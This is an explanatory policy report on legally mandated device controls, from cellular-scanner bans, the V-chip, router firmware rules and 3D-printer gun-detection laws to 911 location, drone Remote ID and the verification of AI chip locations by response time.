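A scanner is a radio that steps quickly through a list of frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists use scanners to follow police, fire and aircraft radio. Early American mobile phones sent speech as ordinary analogue signals between about 824 and 894 MHz, so anyone with a scanner that covered those frequencies could listen to calls. Congress made this a crime in 1986, but callers could not tell when someone was listening.

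In 1992 Congress told the FCC to refuse authorisation to any scanner that could receive cellular frequencies or that its user could readily alter to do so. The instruction was part of the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act, which dealt mostly with premium-rate phone numbers. The FCC put it into rule 15.121, and manufacturers and importers had to comply by April 1994. People could keep the scanners they already owned. The mandate works without any marking because a compliant scanner cannot tune to cellular frequencies.

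Owners of some earlier scanners could remove such a gap by cutting one small component. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), therefore lists changes that count as easy, including clipping or adding a diode, resistor or jumper wire, replacing a plug-in chip, and reprogramming a chip from a personal computer. It was illegal to make a scanner that an owner could unlock in any of these ways.

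Some scanners also picked up calls without being tuned to their frequencies. A scanner typically mixes the incoming signal with one it generates, then amplifies whatever differs from the generated signal by a fixed amount, such as 10.7 MHz. To receive 900 MHz, it might generate 889.3 MHz. But a phone call at 878.6 MHz also differs from 889.3 MHz by 10.7 MHz, so the owner could hear the call while the display showed 900 MHz, which is outside the forbidden band.

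Uniden, a scanner manufacturer, asked the FCC to set a limit on this effect. The FCC agreed, and its order, summarised in the Federal Register (1999), requires scanners to reject cellular signals by at least 38 dB at every frequency they can tune to. That cuts the signal's power by a factor of about 6,300, though a very strong signal from a nearby phone mast might still get through.

The 1999 order closed two other loopholes. The old definition of a scanner covered only radios that switched automatically among four or more frequencies, so a company could avoid the rule by selling a radio that switched among three. The FCC lowered the threshold to two. It also defined test equipment, which the rule exempts, as equipment intended mainly for measurement or scientific investigation, so that companies could not sell ordinary scanners as test equipment.

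The scanner rule is much stricter about tampering than the broadcast flag's "ordinary user" test. Manufacturers must make the tuning, control and filtering circuits inaccessible, and must design the scanner so that trying to add the cellular band will probably stop it working. This is reasonable for a cheap radio, but it would be harsh for an expensive machine that its owner might open for a routine repair.

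The best-known interception took place in December 1996, more than two years after the manufacturing ban began. John and Alice Martin, a couple in Florida, used a scanner to record a conference call in which Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, discussed an ethics case against him with other Republican leaders. One of them, John Boehner, had joined from a mobile phone in his car. The Martins gave the tape to a Democratic congressman, and newspapers published parts of it. The Martins pleaded guilty and paid fines of $500 each. The case shows how little a ban on new devices can do while millions of people still use a signal that older devices can receive. It isn't evidence that new scanners were breaking the rule, since an old or altered scanner would have worked equally well.

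In 1998 the FCC thought the rules had generally kept scanners that tuned directly to cellular frequencies off the market, but had not been completely effective. This is evidence about what manufacturers sold, but we can infer little from it about how many people were listening, which is very hard to measure because eavesdropping on a radio signal leaves no trace.

Digital networks protected callers more than the rule did. A digital call sounds like noise on an analogue scanner, and most networks also encrypted calls between the phone and the mast. Congress had already banned scanners that could be fitted with a decoder for digital calls, but encryption protects callers whatever equipment an eavesdropper owns. The FCC allowed phone companies to close their analogue networks in February 2008, which left the rule with almost nothing to protect. It was still in force in spring 2025, according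 to CustomsMobile's *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* (2025).

### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to let owners block programmes by rating. The function became known as the V-chip, with the V usually taken to stand for violence. The FCC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers* (2014), applied to half of each manufacturer's models from July 1999 and to the rest from the start of 2000. It also covered personal computers that could receive television broadcasts, although Congress had excluded computers from the 1992 audio law.

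The marking is a rating on a scale written by the television industry, which runs from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for adults only. Letters added to a rating warn of violence, sex, bad language or suggestive dialogue. On analogue television, the station sent the rating as data in one line of the vertical blanking interval, where Macrovision put its copy-control pulses. The same line carried subtitles for deaf viewers.

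Suppose Maya sets her television to block anything above TV-PG and chooses a four-digit code. When her son turns to a film rated TV-14, the television reads the rating, compares it with her setting and blocks the picture and sound. Maya can enter the code to watch the film herself. The television normally shows programmes that have no rating, such as most news and sport.

Maya owns the television and controls its V-chip. She can leave blocking off, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) provides that users should be able to override automatic blocking. The FCC therefore did not need robustness rules like those for scanners. The V-chip has to prevent a child with a remote control from bypassing it, and a parent who bought the television has good reason to keep the code secret.

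Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, surveyed American parents in 2004 and found that 15% had ever used one. Many parents who had recently bought a television did not know that it contained a V-chip. Lack of equipment only partly explained the low use. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave V-chip televisions to about 110 families, and after a year only about 8% were using the function.

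These figures show that a mandate can put a function in nearly every home without changing much about what people do there. The V-chip may still have been useful to the parents who wanted it, and other parents lost little beyond paying slightly more for a television. Parents who ignore it may just prefer to choose programmes themselves. A copy limit, by contrast, would fail if few people left it on, because those who switched it off would be the ones it was meant to restrain.

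### Wi-Fi routers and third-party firmware

A Wi-Fi router transmits radio signals, and its software controls their frequency and power. Weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds use some of the same 5 GHz frequencies as routers. A router on those frequencies must check for radar and move to another channel if it detects any. The FCC found that some outdoor wireless equipment had interfered with the radars because people had changed its software to ignore them.

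In March 2014, the FCC adopted a software security requirement for 5 GHz devices. Manufacturers must prevent third parties from reprogramming a device to operate outside the limits for which the FCC certified it. The software must also stop the user from choosing an unapproved frequency, power level or type of signal. The rule suggests methods such as electronic signatures, which let a router reject software that its manufacturer has not approved. It does not specify what level of skill the protection must withstand.

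The rule's wording covers only the radio, but in many routers the same firmware, or built-in software, controls both the radio and everything else. Many owners replace all of this firmware with open-source versions such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT to add features or to keep getting security fixes after the manufacturer stops providing them. A manufacturer could separate the radio's software from the rest, but rejecting all firmware except its own is cheaper.

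The FCC made these fears worse in 2015 when, in guidance that mentioned DD-WRT by name, it asked manufacturers to explain how they protected a device against third-party firmware. Open-source developers and network engineers protested. A group that included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf argued that locked routers would be less secure because owners could not fix flaws that manufacturers ignored. In November 2015 the FCC rewrote the guidance and explained that it wanted to protect the radio settings and was not telling manufacturers to ban open-source firmware.

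The clarification did not remove manufacturers' incentive to block third-party firmware. TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, began doing so on routers for the American market in 2016 and attributed this to the FCC's rules. Its competitor Linksys continued to allow such firmware on some models by storing the radio limits separately from the rest of the software. This showed that a manufacturer could comply without locking its customers out, at least on models whose buyers were willing to pay for the extra work.

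In August 2016 TP-Link settled with the FCC because some of its routers had let users exceed the American power limit at 2.4 GHz by changing the router's country setting. The company paid $200,000 and agreed to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers on ways to allow third-party firmware on its 5 GHz routers without giving users access to the radio settings.

TP-Link's promise did not bind other manufacturers, since no rule required routers to accept third-party firmware. The FCC could have avoided much of the dispute by protecting third-party firmware in the 2014 rule, as Congress protected home taping when it mandated AGC copy control. The rule's effect on radar interference is harder to judge. The FCC was also fining wireless internet companies whose equipment interfered with the radars, so any improvement could have come from the fines.

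### The 3D printer laws

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. More than 3 million of the printers exist worldwide, and some cost only a few hundred dollars, according to *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026). People use them to make toys, spare parts and artificial limbs. Some people also print guns or gun parts from designs they find online. These guns have no serial numbers, and their makers avoid the background check a licensed dealer would carry out.

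American police recovered and sent for federal tracing about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report with these figures did not specify how many were 3D-printed. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Percentage increases that large usually start from a small number, but recoveries clearly rose.

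States first regulated the people involved in 3D-printing guns. By 2025 California had made it illegal to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, and had allowed lawsuits against people who distributed gun designs or promoted printers for gun-making. In 2026 New York and California became the first states to require 3D printers to block the printing of guns. Legislators in Washington State considered a stricter bill and dropped it.

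| | New York | California | Washington (HB 2321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed 27 May 2026 | Signed 26 September 2026 | Died in March 2026 |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues standards | 1 July 2027 |
| What could stop it | A finding that blocking is not feasible | No suitable industry standard by July 2029 | Nothing in the bill |
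| Resistance to tampering | For a working group to recommend | For the state's standards | Must stop "a user with significant technical skill" |
| Main exemption | Gunsmiths with state and federal licences | Printers used only for film and theatre props | Federally licensed gun manufacturers |

LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records that New York passed its mandate as part of the state budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a printer as any machine that makes a solid object from a digital design, including machines that cut metal or wood. The gun detection requirement would apparently also apply to printers that make chocolate ornaments.

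The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires the state to convene experts in printing, artificial intelligence, gun regulation and other subjects before its sales ban can begin. The experts have a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write rules until they decide that it is. The ban starts a year after the rules, or two years and nine months after the experts first meet if everyone takes all the time allowed, so it is unlikely to begin before 2029.

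The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone who has suffered damage can sue. New York also set a penalty of $5,000 per product, but only for a "gun industry member", a term from an earlier law. A company that makes ordinary 3D printers could argue it is not part of the gun industry, so a judge may have to decide whether the penalty applies to the companies that must install the function.

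California's bill changed substantially in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the version of June 2026. Under that version, the state Department of Justice would have published standards by September 2028 and a list of approved printers by June 2029, and the sales ban would have begun in December 2029. Sellers could have owed up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling the blocking function to make guns would have been a crime.

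Over the summer, legislators removed the crime, the penalties and the approved list. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that they also removed the sales ban at one stage. They later restored it with a condition. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the ban takes effect only if ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards for industry, issues a standard for gun-blocking technology that shows the technology is feasible. The Department of Justice must check for such a standard every three months, starting no later than July 2027. If it finds one, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the ban starts a year later.

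If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and used its full two years, the ban would begin in July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and California's mandate may never take effect. Companies that dislike the mandate therefore have a reason to hope that the committee writing the standard works slowly. Senator Hollings's 2002 bill on copy protection instead gave companies a reason to negotiate, because the FCC would have written a standard if industry had failed to agree on one.

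The law's effect on second-hand printers is also unclear. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reported that existing machines are exempt. Their owners can keep using them, but the final text bans the sale of any printer without the technology and, unlike the June version, does not exempt private resale of older machines. The department could add that exemption by regulation. New York's ban does not exempt private resale either.

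The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have moved much faster, with the ban starting in July 2027. Companies would have faced a felony conviction and a fine of up to $15,000. The bill stalled in committee, while a separate bill that focused on people's intent to make guns passed, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. The governor signed that separate bill on 24 March.

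### How a printer would recognise a gun part

Suppose Maya wants to print a bracket for a shelf. She draws it in a design program and opens the file in a slicer, a program that divides the shape into layers. The slicer then writes G-code, a list of instructions for the printer, such as where to move the nozzle and when to push out plastic. The EFF found that the G-code for one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. The printer follows the lines in order, without a model of the finished bracket.

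Under both state laws, a printer must not start a job until a detection program has checked that the file is not for a gun. The FCC's broadcast flag rule similarly required a television to protect a programme until it had checked for the flag. The television only had to look for a few bits in a known place, but nobody who designs an illegal gun will mark the file, so the printer's detection program has to work out what the object is.

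The Washington bill set out three places to put the check:

- The printer's own firmware could examine the G-code.
- The printer could accept G-code from only one slicer, which would examine the design before writing any.
- The printer could accept G-code from several approved slicers, each of which would prove its identity with a digital watermark or something similar.

The EFF argues that most printers have far too little computing power to turn G-code back into a shape and compare it with a library of gun designs. The printer would have to send each job to a remote server instead, which many users would dislike because their designs are private or commercially valuable. It would also need an internet connection, and Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that many printers lack one.

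The EFF therefore expects many manufacturers to tie each printer to one slicer. Maya's slicer would sign her G-code cryptographically, and the printer would reject anything unsigned. If the manufacturer went out of business or stopped updating the slicer, her printer might work badly or not at all. A manufacturer could also use the lock to make her buy its own brand of plastic. The June version of the California bill asked the state to consider designs compatible with open-source software, but only if they were as hard to defeat as closed designs.

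The detection program also needs a way to compare files. The simplest is to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each known gun file and block any file with the same hash. This takes little computing power, but it is almost useless against anyone trying to evade it, because even a tiny change to the file, such as adding a small bump to the gun's grip, produces a different hash and allows the gun to be printed.

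A better method compares shapes. Physna, an Ohio company, sells software that searches for objects by their geometry, and one of its managers told Lieb that the technology "is mature, it's deployed". Such a program could recognise a gun frame even after someone had added the bump. The Washington bill and the June version of California's bill required programs to look for modified versions of known files. New York may build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns seized by police, to help developers. The library would be dangerous if it leaked, so the state must safeguard it against misuse.

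Searching for similar shapes is easier than deciding what a shape is for. Weinberg's example is a gun's safety switch, which looks much like a switch for a door. Rory Mir of the EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble an auto sear, a small part that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Film props and toy guns are harder still to classify, because their designers want them to look real.

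Even a very accurate program could block many more harmless objects than guns. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the program catches 99% of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million jobs there are 100 gun parts, and the program blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99% of the blocked jobs are mistakes. Copycode, the early copy control for digital tape, failed partly because of similar mistakes. The June version of California's bill would have set limits on both kinds of error. The final law leaves those limits to the state's standards.

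### Whether people would get round it

3D printers are also much easier to modify than most devices with mandated controls. Weinberg notes that desktop models descend from open-source machines, that most still run open-source software, and that people can build their own from widely available parts. A single software update could remove the check, and some owners might install the update for other reasons without knowing it had that effect.

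Supporters of these laws often point to office printers and copiers, many of which block the copying of banknotes. Weinberg thinks this works, to the extent that it does, because a few companies make most paper printers and discourage customers from altering them. Many central banks also print a special pattern on their notes for copiers to detect, while 3D printers have no comparable marking to detect.

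Supporters reply that the control doesn't have to stop experts. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, told senators about teenagers who had printed guns in their bedrooms, including one in San Jose with 27 finished or nearly finished weapons. A detection program is most likely to stop a teenager with an unmodified printer and a popular design. The June version of the bill required only that the controls "substantially reduce the likelihood" of foreseeable workarounds, and it stated that they didn't have to be perfect.

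This is a sensible goal, but it faces the same difficulty as the broadcast flag. The EFF argues that skilled users would publish altered designs, such as a gun frame hidden inside a larger ornament that can be cut away after printing. The teenager would then only need to download a different file. The state could add that file to its library, but designers would change it again. How well blocking works therefore depends on how quickly each side responds and how much a gun's shape can change before it stops working. Detection has some advantage on the second point, because a gun part has to fit the other parts, whereas a film can be copied in any format.

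The Association of 3D Printing supports the laws, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that they are "more of a political statement than anything else". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Neither ban has taken effect, so nobody can yet compare gun recoveries before and after. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway because old printers will remain in use and people can buy new ones in other states.

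The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the mandate probably did not violate the constitutional right to bear arms, because it regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. It was less sure about free speech, because courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech, and a law that makes companies install particular software might compel them to speak. The committee called it "a new step" to limit machines that can make much more than guns.

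The EFF worries more broadly that a printer that can check for guns can also check for other things. A company might ask for its trademarked spare parts to be added to the list of blocked objects, or a state might add objects it considers obscene. Neither law authorises this, and legislators would have to vote for it. But much of the cost of a detection system is in building it into the machines, so the next restriction would be easier to propose than the first.

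## Phones and drones required to report their position

The gun-blocking laws require a 3D printer to detect what its owner is making. Two federal mandates concern something simpler, a device's location. The FCC requires mobile phone companies to locate people who call 911, the American emergency number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast their position while they fly. Unlike most 911 callers, some drone pilots do not want the authorities to find them.

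### Locating people who call 911

When someone calls 911 from a landline, the phone company's records show the address. In the early 1990s nothing similar existed for mobile phones, although many people bought them for safety. Americans made almost 18 million mobile calls to 911 and similar numbers in 1994, according to the FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (1996). In that order, the FCC gave mobile phone companies two main duties:

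- By April 1998, they had to send the emergency call centre the caller's number and the location of the mast that received the call.
- By October 2001, they had to provide the caller's latitude and longitude to within 125 metres in 67% of cases.

A circle with a radius of 125 metres covers nearly five hectares, so rescuers might still have had to check many homes. Both duties applied only if the local call centre had asked for the information and could use it, and if there was a way to recover the costs.

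The FCC preferred general performance criteria and left the technical standards to industry committees. Engineers had two main ways to locate a phone. A network method measures the phone's signal at several masts and calculates where it came from. It works with phones that people already own, but it may fail where fewer than three masts are in range. A handset method relies on equipment in the phone, such as a GPS receiver, and works only on phones that have it.

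In practice, the 1996 rule allowed only network methods, as the FCC acknowledged in *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999). Companies had to locate every 911 caller in an area from a fixed date, and they could not have replaced all their customers' phones by then. The FCC therefore let them phase in new phones. In return, it set stricter accuracy targets for handset methods and required companies to start selling the new phones whether or not a call centre had asked for location data.

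The table shows how the targets changed. The figures for 2026 come from eCFR's *911 Service*.

| Rule | Network methods | Handset methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 125 m for 67% of calls | Same target, but the deadline ruled them out |
| 1999 | 100 m for 67%, 300 m for 95% | 50 m for 67%, 150 m for 95% |
| 2026, measured outdoors | 100 m for 67%, 300 m for 90% | 50 m for 67%, 150 m for 90% |
| 2026, indoor and outdoor calls | Full address, or 50 m, for 80% | Same |
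| 2026, height | 3 m up or down for 80% | Same |

The rule binds phone companies rather than manufacturers, but it affected what manufacturers could sell. Under the final schedule, a company that chose a handset method had to ensure that every new digital phone it activated after 2002 could report its location. A manufacturer that left this function out would have lost those companies as customers.

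### Missed deadlines and the height requirement

Phone companies largely missed the 1998 deadline, and many asked for waivers from the 2001 one, some so that they could use a handset method, according to RCR Wireless. In 2000 the FCC had already relaxed the schedule for handset methods, postponing the first location-capable phones by seven months. In a 2001 order, the FCC called the timetable aggressive because the technology still needed to improve.

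Companies could also meet the early targets on average while locating some callers badly. A company that located 75% of 900 city callers to within 100 metres, but only 20% of 100 callers in a rural county, would have located 695 of 1,000 callers, or 69.5%, and passed a 67% target. In 2010 the FCC required companies to meet the targets in each county or each call centre's area. The target for the longer distance is now 90% instead of 95%, but good results in a city can no longer make up for bad ones elsewhere. Companies that use handset methods may exclude up to 15% of counties from the 150-metre target because of dense forest.

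In 2015 the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* extended the rules to indoor callers, as people were giving up their landlines. A company can now comply by sending a street address with the flat or office number, or by locating the phone to within 50 metres. A map position or street address alone is not enough to find someone in a tower block, so the FCC later added a height target. Companies that provide height must measure it to within 3 metres for 80% of calls from capable phones. National companies had to offer either height or a full address in the 25 largest markets by April 2021, in the 50 largest by April 2023 and everywhere by April 2025. In 2020 the FCC rejected a late proposal to weaken the first two deadlines.

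The height that call centres receive is hard to use, because companies measure it from an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. Suppose Maya calls from the sixth floor and her phone reports a height of 215 metres. If the dispatcher knows the ground there is at 198 metres, Maya is about 17 metres up. With storeys of 3 metres and an error of up to 3 metres, she could be on the fifth, sixth or seventh floor. A dispatcher who doesn't know the height of the ground can't narrow her location to those three floors.

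TLP's *FCC Adopts FNPRM Aimed at Improving 911 Location Accuracy* (2025) explains that in March 2025 the FCC proposed that companies report height above the ground instead of height above the ellipsoid. One critic told StateScoop that the standards for newer 911 systems do not support height above the ground and that the change would take years. The privacy group EPIC and others supported more accurate locations as long as the FCC added safeguards. In August 2026 the rule still required height above the ellipsoid.

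### Performance targets and named technologies

The FCC required a result and let phone companies choose how to achieve it, whereas Congress's Macrovision requirement made video recorder manufacturers use a specific technology. Phone companies could therefore adopt better methods, such as using Wi-Fi access points to work out an address, without waiting for the FCC to approve each one.

A performance target can still favour one technology by accident, as the 1996 deadline did. It can also require something nobody can yet deliver. The FCC had to predict how quickly location methods would improve, and was too optimistic. Congress, by contrast, chose a copy control that was already in use.

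Location targets are also harder to check than requirements to include a specific technology. An engineer can find out whether a video recorder responds to AGC copy control by trying to copy a protected tape. To check whether a company meets a location target, the FCC has to specify where to measure, how to combine the results and how long the company may take to find a caller (currently 30 seconds). For indoor calls, companies test their methods independently, collect data on real calls in up to six cities and certify that they use the same technology elsewhere. The FCC then presumes that they comply.

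A percentage target does not cover every caller. If a county has 1,000 outdoor calls, a company that uses a network method must locate 670 callers to within 100 metres and 900 to within 300 metres. The outdoor target sets no limit on the error for the other 100.

### What drones broadcast

Drones already had to carry a registration number on the outside, but nobody on the ground can read it during a flight. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators remotely, the kind of instruction the FCC lacked for the broadcast flag. The FAA published the Remote ID rule in January 2021, after receiving about 53,000 comments, and calls the system a "digital license plate".

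The rule, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, appears in the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It covers drones that owners must register, which generally excludes recreational ones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. Pilots can comply by flying a drone with built-in Remote ID or by attaching a broadcast module to an older one. Without either, they must stay in sight of the drone and inside an approved area, such as a model aircraft club's field.

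| Information | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone's position, altitude and velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's position and altitude | Yes, throughout the flight | No, only the take-off point |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast at least one message a second, and each position must be no more than a second old. This is frequent enough, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves only 20 metres between messages. The reported positions of the drone and the pilot must be accurate to within 100 feet (30 metres) 95% of the time. Altitude must be accurate to within 150 feet for the drone and 15 feet for the pilot. The stricter limit for the pilot might help police to find one who is on a roof or balcony.

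The broadcast must use radio frequencies that ordinary phones and tablets can receive, and a format that no company controls. Like the 911 rule, Part 89 does not name a technology, but a separate industry standard from ASTM International specifies versions of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Manufacturers can use this standard to show that they comply, and they send the FAA a declaration that their product meets the rule.

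### Failures and tampering

A drone with built-in Remote ID must test the function before each flight and report the result to the pilot. It must be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. During flight, it must keep checking the function and warn the pilot of any failure.

The pilot must then land "as soon as practicable". The FAA could have required the drone to land automatically, but that might have brought it down on a busy road. Pilots who use a module must check it before take-off, keep the drone in sight and land if the broadcast stops.

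The FAA requires manufacturers to design drones in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID. The rule does not specify the person's skill or tools. The FCC's rules for the broadcast flag and for radio scanners were more specific. Read literally, the FAA's wording might allow a drone that is only slightly harder to alter than an unprotected one, though the ASTM standard also has requirements on tampering.

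The FAA relies more on the pilot's legal duties. A person may not fly a drone if its built-in Remote ID has been disabled, even by a previous owner. The Audio Home Recording Act has no comparable rule for households.

Messages from drones with built-in Remote ID must include error correction, which repairs accidental damage, but they don't have to include a digital signature or any other proof of who sent them. Someone who receives a message therefore can't be sure that it came from the drone it names. ATSC 3.0 television stations can sign their signals so that receivers can check who sent them.

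### Delays and limited use by police

The FAA postponed enforcement twice. Manufacturers had to comply by 16 September 2022, but the agency said it might not penalise those that complied by 16 December. Pilots had to comply by 16 September 2023. The day before that deadline, the FAA said in a notice that many would find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time, and it gave them until 16 March 2024.

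Police also had trouble using the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups for *Drones* (2024). State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID and said that the FAA had not told them how to use it. The sample was not representative, but it included organisations that should have been among the better informed.

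An officer with the right phone app can see a drone pilot's position but not the owner's name. To find the name, police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also worked on matters such as drug smuggling and usually replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this process with GAO said it would significantly delay their response. A survey of recreational pilots found that they flew about seven times a month for a total of 94 minutes, or about 13 minutes per flight.

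By January 2026 the FAA had improved access by building a system that lets authorised users look up drone registrations, and in March it demonstrated a police application at a conference. GAO still listed its recommendation on a separate Department of Homeland Security app as open, though the department had expected to finish that work by August 2025.

It is hard to say how many pilots comply. The FAA had more than 1 million drones on its register in December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), but owners can register a drone and then fly it without a working broadcast. Counting broadcasts would not give a compliance rate either, because it would miss drones that are not broadcasting. To estimate the rate, the FAA would need to detect drones another way, such as by radar, and check how many were broadcasting.

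In November 2026 the Department of Transportation announced a new process for choosing equipment to detect, track and disable unauthorised drones. Newsweek reported that authorities still struggled to distinguish routine flights from dangerous ones, one of the main problems Remote ID was meant to solve.

### *Brennan v. Dickson*

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned a drone shop, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the rule. He argued that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by letting the government track pilots constantly without a warrant. The court rejected his challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Pillard.

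Brennan challenged the whole rule before anyone had enforced it against him, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every situation. This was very difficult because people usually fly drones where others can see them, and the rule exempts flights indoors and inside netted enclosures. Judge Pillard thought that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone or its controls during a flight.

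The Supreme Court has sometimes found that tracking people in public violates their privacy. In one case, police obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. In another, they attached a GPS tracker to a car for 28 days. Judge Pillard gave three reasons why Remote ID was different:

- The rule requires pilots to have the equipment but does not authorise police to monitor them with it.
- Flights are short and occasional, and by Brennan's own estimate receivers can pick up the signal only within about a mile. The FAA had dropped an earlier plan to send the data over the internet to companies that would store it.
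- The message does not name the pilot or owner, and the FAA restricted access to the register.

The court also rejected Brennan's complaints about how the FAA had written the rule, including its private discussions with an industry group.

The ruling still allows a pilot to argue that Remote ID violates the Fourth Amendment in a particular situation, for example if police used it for continuous surveillance or to reveal what someone was doing at home. Pillard did not decide whether such a case would succeed, or whether the government could rely on exceptions to the warrant requirement, such as the one for closely regulated industries.

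The third reason is weaker than it was in 2022. The FAA could then generally share an owner's details with police only for its own enforcement work, and Pillard noted that it would have to amend a public notice before sharing them more widely. The FAA amended the notice in September 2023 and can now disclose the details to any government agency investigating a possible violation of a law that agency enforces. The other two reasons still apply, so a challenge to the whole rule would probably fail again. Those reasons would also be weaker if the FAA required drones to report over the internet, as some commercial operators want for managing traffic, and if someone kept the records.

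### Owners who want to be found and owners who do not

Location reporting is cooperative when the device's owner wants the report to be accurate, and adversarial when the owner may gain from sending a false report or no report.

The FCC designed the 911 rules for cooperative owners. A person trapped in a burning building wants to send the right location, so the rules do not try to stop people from tampering with their phones. A phone company complies with the height requirement even if a customer declines the technology or turns it off. Companies may use height data only for 911 purposes unless the customer consents or the law requires it, which gives people less reason to turn the technology off. The FCC directs its tests and deadlines at phone companies, which are reluctant because they have to pay for the system. The rules would work less well against hoax callers, whom the FCC was not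 trying to stop.

The FAA considered both cooperative and uncooperative owners, but it designed Remote ID mainly for the cooperative. It works well for a pilot who strays too close to an airport by mistake, because police can find the pilot and explain the rules. The take-off restriction and the tamper-resistance requirement should also deter people who would turn the broadcast off if it took only a moment, but they are unlikely to stop a smuggler who is willing to build or alter a drone.

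The system can still help with smugglers indirectly. If most pilots comply, a drone that isn't broadcasting looks suspicious, and police can concentrate on it. But they first have to detect it some other way, and some silent drones are legal because they are very light or flying in an approved area. A false message could do more harm than silence, because it might make a dangerous flight look routine or send police to the wrong place.

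Digital signatures could show that a message came from a registered device, but not that the device had its position right. Checking the position requires a measurement that the owner does not control, such as a radar reading. Network methods for locating phones provide one, because the masts measure the phone's signal instead of relying on its own report. Since 911 callers rarely lie about where they are, the FCC could let companies rely on the phone's report if it was accurate enough. When the owner has a reason to lie, as a company with smuggled AI chips would, a rough measurement from outside may be more useful than a precise report from the device.

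## Proposals to require location verification in AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China, but a company that sells a chip often doesn't know where it ends up. Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others go through a server manufacturer or a distributor and then a reseller. Any of the later owners can sell them to a barred buyer. Members of Congress therefore want exported chips to provide evidence of their location.

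American law does not generally hold Nvidia responsible for such a resale unless the company knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The reseller is liable even if it is a foreign company, but it is hard to pursue because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, may need the reseller's records and a foreign government's help.

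Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips into China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Vietnam Star reported that the Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

### How response time limits a chip's distance

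The best-known method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

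The number must be random so that nobody can record the chip's answers in advance. The signature proves which chip sent the answer, while drones' Remote ID messages are not required to include such proof.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A message has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose Maya runs a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and has permission to use American chips there. A landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km away, sends a challenge to one of her chips and receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

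The true distance is shorter than the limit because indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip needs to sign all make the chip look farther away than it is. The limit is wrong only if the signal travels faster than the server's operator assumed. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip delay. Maya's chip would then be within 900 km of Singapore, which still rules out Hainan.

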